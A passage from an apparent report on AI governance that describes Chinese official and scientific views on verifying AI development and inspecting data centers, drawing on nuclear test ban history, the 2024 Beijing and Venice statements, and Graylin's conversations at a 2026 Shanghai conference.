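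### Chinese views on inspection

Chinese officials have said very little in public about foreign inspection of data centers, but their record on nuclear testing suggests they would be cautious. In the negotiations that led to the 1996 test ban treaty, China wanted on-site inspections to be hard to trigger and objected to using other countries' satellite intelligence as grounds for one. Under the treaty, an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

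Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese and Western researchers issued a statement in Beijing calling on governments to register training runs above a set amount of compute. That September, a similar group in Venice asked governments to fund research into ways for states to check one another's claims about AI safety. Both statements support verification, but neither binds the Chinese government or proposes admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centers.

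Graylin found similar support at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Several people he spoke to proposed, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the IAEA. This probably means common tests for AI models, which would not require counting chips. He also reports that Chinese regulators mostly understand AI safety as control of information, and that they would welcome proposals to prevent attacks by criminals or terrorists more than proposals about losing control of AI. Advocates of limits on training compute usually justify them by the risk of losing control.

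The people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. He also doubts that Washington has the officials to carry out a technical arrangement with China or the domestic support to sustain one.
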